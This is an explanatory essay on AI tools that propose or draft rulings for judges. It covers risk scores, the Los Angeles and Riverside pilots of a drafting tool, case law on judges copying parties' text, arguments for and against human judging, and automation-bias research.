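# AI-proposed decisions in court: deference, explanation and the judge's responsibility

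## What does it mean for a machine to propose a decision to a judge?

A decision-support system is software that informs or proposes a decision that a human formally makes. Criminal courts in the United States have used one kind, the risk assessment, since at least the 1970s. It scores the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, usually with a simple statistical formula. Newer systems use language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can write answers, summaries and drafts, including a complete ruling for a judge to edit and sign. Most systems that courts are now adopting use language models, but researchers have studied risk scores far more closely.

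Formally, neither kind reduces the judge's authority. The judge may accept, change or reject what the software produces, and signs the order. Whether the judge still decides in any fuller sense depends on things the signature does not show, such as what the judge saw first and whether the judge would have caught a wrong answer.

### One motion, from filing to signature

In a routine civil dispute in California, a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof, and the builder refuses to hand over its emails with the roofing supplier. The homeowner files a motion to compel, which asks the court to order the builder to produce the emails, and supports it with a legal brief and exhibits. The builder files an opposition, and the homeowner files a reply. A research attorney, a lawyer on the court's staff, reads the file, looks up the law and writes the judge a memo. The judge may then post a tentative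 ruling, a provisional decision that both sides can read before the hearing. After hearing argument, the judge signs an order that grants or denies the motion.

Software can be used at almost any of these steps. A search tool can find earlier cases on when a company may withhold its emails, and a summary tool can condense the filings to a page. Neither recommends a ruling, but a summary that omits the builder's best argument makes a ruling against the builder more likely.

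A prediction estimates a fact or future event without advising the judge what to do. For example, a system might estimate that judges grant 70 percent of motions like this one. A recommendation names an outcome, such as "grant". A draft ruling adds written reasons, and the judge can edit and sign it. Here, "proposal" means either a recommendation or a draft ruling, since both name an outcome.

### From prediction to draft ruling

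*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) sorts decision-making settings into four categories by how heavily they rely on an algorithm. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, had bail decisions in mind. The classification needs a fifth category to cover language models.

| Setting | What reaches the judge | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No algorithm | The file and the arguments | A bail decision with no score |
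| Prediction | An estimate | "Moderate risk" |
| Prediction plus recommendation | An estimate and a named outcome | "Moderate risk; release without money bail" |
| Draft ruling (not on Albright's list) | An outcome with written reasons | A tentative order granting the motion to compel |
| Binding rule | Nothing left to decide | Automatic release below a set score |

Someone has to make a policy choice to turn a prediction into a recommendation, as Kentucky shows. Judges there decide whether a defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay and spent the next 83 days in jail.

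Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could hear a defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) but got no advice on what to do with it. Then the legislature passed a law recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The formula behind the levels stayed the same. About 90 percent of cases fell into those two levels, yet judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation that matched judges' existing practice would have covered scores below 4 points, while the legislature's covered scores below 14.

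Nothing in the formula makes 14 a better cutoff than 4. So when a judge follows a recommendation of this sort, any authority the judge gives up goes to whoever set the cutoff, not to a machine. In Kentucky that was an elected legislature, and elsewhere it might be a court administrator or a vendor. Albright found that the recommendation changed judges' decisions even where the prediction gave them no new information.

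A draft ruling does not fit neatly on the scale. It is closer to the binding rule than a bare recommendation is, because it leaves the judge less to produce, but it need not contain a prediction. It adds reasons, meaning the public legal justification that a judge gives for a decision and answers for. A judge who is given only "moderate risk; release" still has to work out what to say about the particular defendant, whereas a draft supplies that as well.

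Reasons also differ from explanations, which are accounts of why a system produced its output, such as "The score is 12, and 7 of those points come from a pending case". A paragraph on why the builder's emails are relevant to the dispute about the roof is a reason, and it may have little to do with why the software wrote "granted".

### How the software reaches its output

Kentucky's score was simple enough to work out by hand. State officials analysed the state's own court records using regression, a statistical method for measuring how strongly past facts go together with a later outcome, and turned the result into a checklist. McKay reprints the twelve questions in use from March 2011 until mid-2013. A new charge while another case is pending adds 7 points, by far the heaviest weight. Prior misdemeanour convictions add 2, a history of drug or alcohol abuse adds 2, and the lack of a verified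 means of support adds 1. A defendant with all four has 12 points, inside the moderate band of 6 to 13. One earlier failure to appear on a misdemeanour charge would add 2 more, raising the total to 14, the bottom of the high band.

Within 24 hours of booking, a court employee collected the answers in an interview and telephoned a judge, who decided in a few minutes. Judges heard only the level, not the number, so a 6 sounded the same as a 13, but a 14 sounded quite different.

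The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 US counties use, works in much the same way, with nine factors and weights drawn from a dataset of 750,000 observations. It predicts failure to appear, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. According to the project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the first two are scored from 1 to 6, and the third is a flag that is either present or absent. APPR's *How It Works* tells courts to read the scores alongside a "Release Conditions Matrix" that each locality develops for itself, so two counties can have identical predictions and still recommend different release conditions. COMPAS, another widely known risk assessment, is less open; Albright describes it as a black box with hundreds of inputs.

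A language model produces a draft differently. In the usual design, the software first cuts the filings and a library of case law into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question to be decided, such as whether the builder may withhold its emails, and picks out the passages whose numbers are closest. It then gives those passages to the model with instructions. The model writes the draft one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each one using the probabilities it has learned for what comes next. Current models often write out pages of working before they start the draft. The software doesn't need to calculate the chance that the homeowner deserves to win, and the draft contains an outcome because a ruling has to have one.

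Giving a model real documents makes invented cases rarer. As Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a survey of US federal judges, it is harder to stop a model from misdescribing what a real case held. Judges in the survey described both kinds of error. One judge's law clerk finished a memo and then put the same question to an AI tool, and ten of the eleven cases in the tool's version were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague about a machine-written transcript summary that included a witness who never testified.

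Many legal tools now link each statement in a draft to a page in the file, which helps with errors like these. But if the search step missed a passage, the draft has no link to it, and the judge could check every statement without learning that the passage was left out.

### Agreeing, deferring and overriding

Suppose an AI system drafts an order granting a homeowner's motion, and the judge reads the file, finds that it supports the draft, and signs. The judge has agreed with the draft, which is unobjectionable. Deference means adopting a proposal because the system made it, whether or not it is right. A judge who would have signed a draft denying the same motion just as readily has deferred. The signed order looks the same in both cases, and judges should often adopt a good tool's drafts, so the rate at which they adopt proposals is a poor measure of deference.

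Over-reliance means following a wrong proposal when one's own judgement would have done better. Suppose the builder's opposition shows on page forty that the homeowner's lawyer already has the emails. The draft misses this and the judge signs it, but would have caught the point by working from the file without a draft. The worry predates AI. One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues feared that when editing the work of human staff "I'll gloss over some nuance", and thought that AI multiplied the risk.

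Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of information. A judge who stops opening the exhibits once AI summaries start to arrive shows this bias, even if every summary is accurate. Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or answer on later judgement, even when that figure carries no information, and it can affect a more careful judge. If an AI draft awards a homeowner $9,000 in attorney fees, a judge who distrusts the number and recalculates it may settle on $8,000, but would have reached $5,000 without the draft. Telling judges to read the whole file is a sensible response to automation bias, but it is much less clear that this reduces anchoring.

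An override is a human decision that departs from the system's proposal. In Kentucky, an override took a few words on the telephone, such as "flight risk". Overriding a draft ruling takes more work, because the judge has to discard the reasons as well as the outcome, then write new reasons or ask the software for a draft that goes the other way. Rules on AI often mention human oversight, meaning a rule or design that gives a person the power and the means to check, change or stop a system's output. Every judge in these examples has the power, but crowded courts are short of the means, chiefly time and a readable file, and that shortage is usually why they wanted the software.

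### How far use has gone

Some courts outside the United States already have software that generates text. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, compare Brazil, China and the United States. (The paper is unrelated to the JudgeGPT assistant that judges in Pakistan have used.) Brazilian courts, which face the world's highest rate of litigation, are building their own generative systems. Brazil's national rules class some uses as high-risk and prohibit others, including predicting reoffending from personality traits. In China, a national system for finding similar cases also drafts judgments. American courts have adopted AI more slowly and in a piecemeal way, which Ferrari and colleagues attribute partly to early trouble with risk assessments and partly to the lack of central court management.

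In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges then serving, and 112 replied. About 62 percent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 percent did so weekly or daily. The most common tool was the AI research feature of Westlaw, a legal database, which 38 percent had used, followed by ChatGPT at 29 percent.

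The breakdown by task is more informative about proposals than the headline figure. At the end of 2025, judges in this group were mostly using AI to find and read material. Thirty percent used it for legal research and 15.5 percent for reviewing documents. Only 1.8 percent, two judges out of 110, used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Five judges (4.5 percent) used it to inform decisions, and two used it to make them, though it is unclear what those two meant by that.

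The judges' figures are self-reported. A draft can also reach a judge through a law clerk. The judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and 40 percent said that others in their chambers used it for legal research. Several admitted that they did not know what their staff did. A third of the judges permitted AI in chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy.

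The survey has limits. Nearly four in five of the judges approached did not answer. If none of those 390 used AI, the true share of users in the sample would be 14 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is believable, but the margin of error that Jaitley and colleagues give, about 9 points either way, covers only random sampling error and not bias from who chose to reply. Some answers are also inconsistent. When asked about tasks, 51 percent said they did not use AI in their work, although fifteen of those judges had just reported using particular tools, three of them weekly. Only six appeals judges took part. The survey also left out state judges, who make up most of the American bench and work in the courts where the more ambitious AI trials are under way.

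### The Learned Hand pilots in California

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year. In February 2026 it began testing a tool from Learned Hand, a company that sells only to courts. According to the company, judges upload the case materials, and the tool organises the record, does research and analysis, and writes drafts suited to the type of motion, with links back to the file. The company says its users also include the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states.

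Six Los Angeles judges, roughly one in a hundred of the court's judicial officers, have access to the tool along with their research attorneys, but the contract allows wider use. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a May 2026 investigation by a nonprofit newsroom that obtained court documents, reports that the contract is worth roughly $314,000 and describes a roadmap for testing the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. In criminal cases, the contract allows its use on motions to suppress, which determine what evidence the prosecution may present, and on motions by people seeking freedom after a conviction. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters that the tool would stay in the civil division "until the court leadership is comfortable". Officials would not describe their criteria in detail. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy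 and bias, but it had not published any results when the article appeared.

The Superior Court of Riverside County, also in Southern California, has a smaller, $10,000 agreement under which seven civil and probate attorneys try the tool out, mainly on research memos. The court's chief executive says nobody there uses it to draft tentative rulings. In emails behind the agreement, Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, proposed starting with one common civil motion and then expanding quickly, and asked the court for a list of the motions "that generate the most pain". The court named disputes over evidence-gathering and attorney fees. For criminal cases, it suggested those with the largest paper records, such as death penalty petitions. Workload is a natural basis for deciding where to use a labour-saving tool, but it also favours the cases where a mistake does the most harm and where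 checking the draft against the record takes longest.

The parties to a case may never learn that AI was used. Both courts' policies require disclosure only for a document written entirely with generative AI. Read literally, that means a judge who rewrites one paragraph of a twenty-page AI draft doesn't have to disclose anything.

It is unclear whether the Los Angeles pilot touches live cases. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing uses motions that judges have already decided, kept apart from live cases, and that the court remains "several months, if not years, away" from using such a tool in practice. The contract, however, permits testing on live cases, and other accounts seem to conflict with the spokesperson's. Slayton said that the six judges and their attorneys use the tool to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, but a tentative ruling has little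 use once a motion has been decided. The March announcement referred to judges preparing for "cases before them". Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know that the tool is being tested on their cases, and no later report appears to have resolved whether the pilot involves live cases.

A judge on the court, speaking anonymously, objected to one possible use of the tool. At a luncheon in March, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues that it might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was tainted by racial bias. According to the anonymous judge, who was there, the software would generate a tentative decision on whether to deny a petition or let it go forward. Slayton and Klapper deny any such plan, though a spokesperson confirmed that the contract would allow it.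 The judge feared that courts would take the software's answer as a reference point and "then get stuck to that initial analysis".

This fear of anchoring comes from someone describing a use that has not begun, so it is not evidence that anchoring happens. But these petitions would be a bad place to find out whether it does, because they come directly from people in prison, and the court appoints a lawyer only after it has found some merit in the claim. When the draft arrived, the petitioner might have nobody to point out what it had missed.

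## What must a judge decide personally, even when an adviser is more accurate?

People who worry that software is taking authority away from judges may have any of four things in mind.

- Legal power is the capacity to make an order that binds the parties.
- Causal influence is the extent to which the outcome depends on someone or something. A draft has it if a different draft would have led to a different order.
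- Understanding is a grasp of the facts, the arguments and why one side should win.
- Answerability is the duty to account for a mistake and bear its consequences.

In the earlier example of the motion over the builder's emails, the AI draft grants the motion but does not account for page forty of the builder's opposition, which shows that the homeowner's lawyer already has the emails. The judge, who has thirty other motions that morning, skims the draft, finds it sensible and signs it.

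A judge who defers to an AI-drafted order keeps all of her legal power, because the order needs her signature, but the influence over its content lies with the software and the people who set it up. Suppose the order requires a builder to search for documents that the other side holds. Two weeks later his lawyer asks why, and the judge can't say, because any understanding of the file that went into the order was the software's, if software can understand anything. She remains partly accountable, since an appeals court would still correct her and her reputation would suffer, but the only explanation she can give is that the draft missed something. The court's administrators and the software company both reply that judges must review every draft, so the builder never gets an explanation.

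### The help that judges already accept

A tired law clerk could also have missed page forty, and judges have long relied on clerks. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, traces the practice to Justice Horace Gray, who paid the US Supreme Court's first law clerk himself. Congress began funding clerks for the Court in 1886. Their work grew from stenography to research and then to drafting, and the profession got used to each change.

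Ehrlich, an appellate lawyer, has watched one California appeals court separate drafting from judging. Division Two of the Fourth Appellate District, in Riverside, sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal, and they argue the case from it a month or two later. The justices sometimes refer to "what the tentative says" as though its author were not in the room, probably because a research attorney wrote most of it. This is one lawyer's impression, and justices who talk this way may still know the record thoroughly. Ehrlich likes the system because he can challenge a mistake before it becomes final, and he thinks having AI write the tentative opinions would be a small change.

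Federal trial judges in the United States also get help from magistrate judges, who have narrower powers. A magistrate judge can hear a motion and recommend a ruling. The parties then have fourteen days to object. The district judge must decide afresh any part they object to, but need not hear the witnesses again. If nobody objects, the district judge may do little more than sign an order adopting the recommendation.

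The third kind of help comes from the parties. After a trial without a jury, the judge has to set out the facts he or she has found. Busy judges often ask the lawyers to propose the text, and some ask only the winning side's lawyers.

A clerk has no stake in the outcome, but the parties never see the clerk's memo. A party's proposed findings are partisan, but everyone knows that, and the opponent can check them line by line. A magistrate judge's recommendation is neutral and the parties can read it, which may be why the law lets district judges rely on it so heavily. If an AI draft stays in chambers, the parties can't see it and have to trust that it is neutral. Posting it as a tentative ruling would let them respond, although under the Los Angeles and Riverside policies they might not learn that software wrote most of it.

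That neutrality can fail without anyone intending it. In *Judging AI* (2025), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, describes asking an AI tool to draft an opinion on one claim in a voting-rights case after he had published his own findings. The two sides disagreed about which legal standard applied. The tool used the plaintiffs' standard, as Rodriguez had, but he suspected that it did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. The tool had no legal database and ran on a model from 2024, so a current system might do better. Still, a draft that favours whichever side files more would have the main fault of party-written findings, and the other side would not know to object.

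### Judges who copied

Courts have had to decide how much a judge may copy from the winning party's brief, because the losing party can compare the judgment with that brief and count the matching paragraphs.

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). A schoolteacher sued the city for sex discrimination after a committee passed her over for the job of recreation director and chose a man. After a trial, the judge issued a short memorandum in her favour and asked her lawyer to write fuller findings. The city objected to the proposed findings in detail, her lawyer replied, and the judge then issued findings of his own. The federal appeals court, which had often condemned letting the winner write the findings, thought the practice justified close scrutiny of the record and reversed the decision.

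The Supreme Court restored it. Even when a judge adopts a party's findings word for word, Justice White wrote, "the findings are those of the court", and an appeals court may overturn them only for clear error. The Court also saw no reason to doubt that these findings were "the judge's own considered conclusions", because he had set the framework before the lawyer wrote anything, given the city a chance to respond, and produced a final text that differed considerably from the lawyer's.

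The American rule demands very little proof, and it gives considerable protection to findings that a judge adopts from someone else. Under the clear-error standard, an appeals court must accept a trial judge's findings if they are a plausible account of the evidence, even if it would have weighed that evidence differently. The U.S. Supreme Court justified this deference partly by the expertise trial judges gain from finding facts and partly by their chance to observe witnesses. If a judge signs findings that a language model wrote, an appeals court might defer to expertise that the judge never applied.

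The English case, Crinion v IG Markets, involved more copying. IG Markets sued a father and son over debts on their trading accounts and won in full. According to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013), a law firm's summary, the judge had worked from an electronic copy of the closing submissions by the company's barrister. He kept the structure and all the headings, and left about 94 percent of the wording unchanged. The Crinions argued that he had abdicated his responsibility to think for himself. The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses* quotes their lawyers as saying that whether he had done so was "of its nature unknowable". The lawyers argued that the court should therefore go by the impression the judgment gave.

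The Court of Appeal agreed that the judgment gave a bad impression and called the copying "thoroughly bad practice", but dismissed the appeal with some hesitation. According to New Law Journal's digest of the ruling, *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), a judge who relies on one side's text must make clear that he or she has fully considered the other side's case and exercised independent judgement, but a seriously defective judgment doesn't necessarily mean an injustice. The appeal judges were satisfied that the trial judge had done his essential job and that his reasons were clear enough.

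One of them, Sir Stephen Sedley, cared most about the losing side. His reasons appear in the comments on *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself*, a 2013 post on the Canadian legal blog Slaw. He wrote that the principal function of a reasoned judgment is arguably "to explain to the unsuccessful party why they have lost". He thought this sort of copying was unacceptable even when the text matched what the judge believed.

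In the Canadian case, which arose from a birth, a mother and her brain-damaged son sued a hospital, a nurse and three doctors. The trial judge found all five liable and awarded $4 million. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013) records that 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment reproduced the plaintiffs' closing submissions without acknowledgement. The appeal court below had split two to one. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) explains that the majority there treated copying on this scale as strong evidence in itself that the judge had not acted independently, and ordered a new trial.

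The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that the judge had done what he had sworn to do. To rebut the presumption, the losing side needed cogent evidence that would lead a reasonable person, aware of all the circumstances, to conclude that he "did not put [his] mind to" the evidence and the issues and decide them impartially. Copying alone was not enough, and neither was the missing attribution, since a judge can credit a source without thinking about what it contains. The Court was satisfied because the trial judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, stated his final conclusions in his own words and changed the damages they asked for.

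The Court then dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants on the merits. For example, the trial judge had held the nurse and the hospital liable for responding too slowly, although the evidence showed that nobody could have delivered the baby in time. Legally, the trial judge had still decided the case himself, even though he got most of it wrong.

Challenges of this kind sometimes succeed. A commenter on Slaw's post recalls Sorger v. Bank of Nova Scotia (1998), in which Ontario's Court of Appeal allowed an appeal because nothing suggested that the trial judge had tried to consider the case fairly. In a 2019 Singapore case, a judge had copied one party's submissions, including a typing error. The appeal court did not defer to his decision, but reached the same result after weighing the evidence itself.

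A more recent ruling suggests that the amount of copying matters less than what was copied. In *DJP and others v DJO* (2025), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a decision by an arbitration tribunal, a private panel that the parties agree to be bound by. The tribunal had taken at least 212 of the decision's 451 paragraphs from two related disputes, a far smaller share than in the English or Canadian cases. But the copied text included arguments that nobody had made in this arbitration, the wrong version of a contract clause and the wrong country's arbitration statute. The court upheld an order setting the whole decision aside. It had reason to be stricter than a court reviewing a judge, because arbitration usually allows no appeal on the merits. It also objected to the use of material that some of the parties had never seen and could not answer.

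An AI draft that stays in chambers raises the same objection and would be much harder to challenge. The losing parties in these cases all had, or could get, the original text to compare with the decision, but nobody outside the court has the AI draft. A good drafting tool also summarises both sides, answers the loser's arguments and uses fresh wording, so its output would have most of the features that reassured the courts in Anderson, Crinion and Cojocaru, whether or not the judge had opened the file.

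Under these cases, a judge must personally consider the evidence and both sides' arguments and reach a conclusion on each main issue. None of the courts required judges to write the text of the judgment themselves, though they may learn something about a case by doing so. *Justice Shortchanged?* (Chong, 2022) treats responsible judicial writing as an ethical obligation, which could bind a judge even where an appeal would fail.

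### Is an AI just another clerk?

Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, describes its product as a digital law clerk for judges who can't afford a real one. John Kralik, who spent sixteen years as a Los Angeles judge, rejects the comparison. In *Keep humans on the bench* (2026), he recalls throwing away some research attorneys' memos because the parties had already given him two bad briefs and he didn't need a third. He came to trust other attorneys, and the last of them learned his views well enough to work as an extension of his approach.

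He has a point that individual judges don't choose the AI adviser. The court's leadership signed the contract with Learned Hand, and the company decides which language models to use, reportedly a mixture from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A judge can ignore a draft but has much less influence over later ones. Judges who share a pool of court attorneys can't freely choose their advisers either, so the difference is greatest when the comparison is with a clerk whom the judge personally hired and trained.

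Clerks and language models are more evenly matched when a judge questions them about a draft. A clerk can remember which exhibits she read and which point bothered her, and can tell the judge. A judge can question a model at any hour and without embarrassment, and can tell it to write the best case against its own draft. But when a model explains why it wrote the draft, it generates new text, which may not describe how the draft came about. A clerk's answers may also be incomplete, because a young clerk who hopes for a reference has reason to keep her doubts to herself.

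The comparison between an AI tool and a law clerk is weakest on repeated errors. If 100 judges each rely on their own clerk, and each clerk independently has a 5 percent chance of misreading a new statute, about five judges will get the statute wrong. The losing parties in those cases can point to the other rulings when they appeal. If all 100 judges instead follow the same tool, with the same 5 percent chance of error, the expected number of wrong judges is still five, but there is a 5 percent chance that all of them are wrong and otherwise none are. When all of them are wrong, their rulings agree, so nothing suggests a mistake.

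This exaggerates the difference between law clerks and a shared AI tool. Clerks went to similar law schools and use the same databases, so their errors are not really independent. If a tool has 100 users, one of them may well notice a mistake, and the company can then correct it for every court at once. Kralik's argument is stronger for questions that no appeals court has settled, because one tool used everywhere would tend to supply one answer. He values disagreement among trial judges on these questions because it gives the higher courts several worked-out answers to compare.

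Judges are formally responsible for mistakes in their rulings, whether a clerk or software introduced them. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, uses the judiciary's secure chatbot to check his finished judgments for clarity and consistency. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), he says that judges take full personal responsibility for rulings in their names, and that blaming the AI for an invented case would be "obviously ridiculous". Kralik asks how a litigant is supposed to find the programmers, but litigants can't usually find the clerk either. The practical difference is inside the court, where a judge who discovers an error can ask the clerk what happened and stop relying on her, and the clerk has her own career at stake.

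Legally, AI is like a clerk, and it is also rather like one when a judge questions it. But courts select it differently, and its mistakes spread differently. Both differences grow as more judges use the same system.

### The case for following the better adviser

The best-known argument for trusting an adviser who is better than the judge comes from *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) by Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA. He would judge an AI by its work. If software can write persuasive opinions that regularly win competitions against human judges, and if it is secure against hacking, then "we should in principle accept it as a judge", even though no human judgement lies behind the opinions. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) reports that a panel of people would compare the opinions. It also reports that Volokh argued in a lecture that it is hard to say why anyone should prefer "judges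 who are proven to produce a worse work product".

Volokh was writing about AI that holds the office of judge, but his argument also applies to AI that advises one. Suppose that a tool would decide 90 of 100 motions correctly, a judge working alone would decide 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 motions, and the tool will be right on 18 of those and the judge on 8. A judge who always follows the tool makes 10 mistakes, and one who always follows her own judgment makes 20. She can beat the tool by overriding it selectively, but only if more than half of her overrides are correct. If her only reason for overriding it is that she disagrees, fewer than a third will be correct. Research on bail suggests that many judges don't override accurately enough to beat a tool.

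Each extra mistake harms someone, such as the builder who pays for a pointless search or a defendant who stays in jail. On this view, a judge who insists on deciding personally is asking the parties to accept that harm.

Consistency is another attraction. Two judges in the same building may rule differently on identical facts, which is hard to justify to the person who gets the less favorable ruling. Klapper hopes that people will get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California, although the two states' laws sometimes call for different results. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, extends the idea into a challenge to textualists, who think that judges should apply the words of a statute and leave policy to the legislature. He imagines a new country in 2030 where elected humans write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies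 them. It can also give an opinion in advance, so people can find out how the law applies to them before they act. Kieffaber argues that anyone who thinks a judge's whole job is to apply the text has to welcome a machine that does it better.

The obvious difficulty is measuring accuracy, because the 90 and the 80 are meaningful only if somebody knows the right answers. Courts can at least observe whether a released defendant comes back for trial, but nothing comparable shows whether a ruling on a motion to compel was right. Volokh's competition is an ingenious substitute, but it measures what experienced readers find persuasive. The draft that missed page forty might easily persuade a panel that hadn't read the opposition. The problem looks solvable, though a proper test would be slow and expensive. The evaluators would need the full record, and some of the cases would need to have awkward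 facts buried deep in the file.

The arithmetic also holds only if the judge has no information that the adviser lacks. If she has found something important in the file that the draft left out, her override is very likely right. She has to open the file to find it, so the case for giving great weight to a better adviser does not by itself justify signing the draft without reading the file.

### The case for a human decision

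Kralik first points to California's constitution, which treats judges as persons and requires them to be lawyers or former judges, and to its statutes, which refer to judges who "hear" cases and have a duty to decide them. These provisions establish who holds legal power in California, but not how much influence a draft may have. Kralik also acknowledges that this is the law "for now".

His deeper argument is that human judges tire, lose patience and believe people they shouldn't, but they do so in the open, where an appeals court or a disciplinary commission can correct them. The same human nature lets them show mercy, or look harder for a just answer when precedent doesn't supply one. He admits that computers may do parts of the job better. He also offers courts a model, the policy of ADR Services, a private dispute-resolution firm he is affiliated with. Under it, arbitrators may not delegate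 to AI their factual findings, legal conclusions, judgements about who is telling the truth or drafting of awards. Many clerks now do some of that work, so a court that applied the rule to every adviser would also have to change what its clerks do.

Other judges share the conclusion but don't always argue for it. Rodriguez does not advocate AI as a substitute for judicial decision-making, but his reasons are inaccuracy and anchoring, which better tools and procedures might cure. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's 2023 prediction that "human judges will be around for a while", but that remark gives no reason why they should be.

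A stronger argument for human judges doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make it in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), which *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), a philosophical case against AI judges, cites as sharing its intuition. They expect arguments about machine error to lose force, and base the case for human judges on democratic equality. The person who judges should be someone who could, in principle, be in the defendant's place and be judged in turn. Unlike a human judge who sends someone to prison, software doesn't live under the same criminal law as the defendant, however accurate it becomes.

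The idea that people should be judged by a fellow citizen is appealing in a criminal court. It is less appealing in a dispute between a builder and a homeowner about emails, where both might gladly give up a fellow citizen's judgement for a quick and correct ruling. Anyone who defends the idea must also explain why a human clerk's draft that the judge hasn't read would be any better than an AI's, since the clerk is a fellow citizen but has no authority to judge.

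Ehrlich thinks that AI can match or beat judges at finding and applying the law, keeping personal interests and feelings out of decisions, and getting through cases. But he thinks it lacks conscience, by which he means the capacity to see that a legally correct outcome is unacceptable and to look for a legitimate way around it. He therefore suggests that AI would suit the many cases that settled rules can resolve, while humans would keep those that depend on resolving a conflict between values.

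This has two problems. First, not everyone wants judges to use their conscience. A judge who bends a statute to avoid a harsh result makes the law less predictable, and Ehrlich concedes that judges do this unevenly and often hide it inside ordinary legal reasoning. Kieffaber's textualist would call it a fault. Second, a case that looks routine may turn out not to be, and a judge can sense that something is wrong only if she knows the facts. Ehrlich himself warns that if AI does the legal analysis well enough, review may become perfunctory and judges may get out of the habit of using their conscience. In terms of the four kinds of authority, he wants judges to hand over much of the understanding but keep the part of judging that depends on it.

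In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered several possible foundations for a legal right to have a human decide, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the need for individual treatment. He found that none of them justified a general right. He proposed instead a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision.

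Huq's argument is a useful corrective, because human decisions often fail the standards that people invoke against machines. A hurried bail hearing by telephone gives the defendant little participation and few reasons. But the right he proposes instead suits predictions better than draft rulings. A risk score is calibrated, in the usual statistical sense, if about 30 percent of the people who score 30 percent go on to miss court. A draft ruling about the builder's emails contains no such number to check, so someone would first have to work out what the right would guarantee.

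### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute over AI-proposed decisions is about avoidable flaws in the tools, such as hidden bias, closed development and errors that spread through a whole court. Suppose those flaws are gone. The tool has beaten human judges in fair tests on every type of motion, litigants can inspect it, and this time its draft on the builder's emails is correct. If the judge signs the draft without opening the file, has the builder lost anything?

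Someone who follows Volokh would have trouble saying what went wrong, because the ruling is right and the reasons are good. Kralik would say the builder had a claim to a hearing from a person with a duty to decide, and didn't get one. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would also object, on grounds of equality. Ehrlich's answer depends on whether the case was routine, which the judge doesn't know. They disagree about whether a decision by a responsible person is worth something to the parties apart from its accuracy, and if so, how many extra mistakes it is worth, a disagreement no benchmark will settle.

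Even those who agree with Volokh can object to a judge signing an order she hasn't read, because his proposal openly makes the AI the judge. In this example, the order still carries a human judge's name, which implies that she considered the builder's case when she didn't. The courts in Anderson, Crinion and Cojocaru all assumed that a judge had considered the case. If accuracy is a good enough reason to let the software decide, it is a reason to change the law and state on the order that the software decided.

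## Why do people in other fields defer to automated advice?

Whether a judge checks a draft before signing it depends partly on psychology, and most of the evidence comes from people who aren't judges. Aviation researchers began studying the problem in the 1990s, as computers took over much of the work of monitoring aircraft. They found that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. The judge who signs the draft on the builder's emails makes both errors at once. She doesn't look for page forty because the draft leaves it out, and she accepts the draft's "granted" without checking it.

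### The flight simulations

The psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, ran the best-known experiments. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They steered with a joystick, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and said which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

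The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65 percent), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none.

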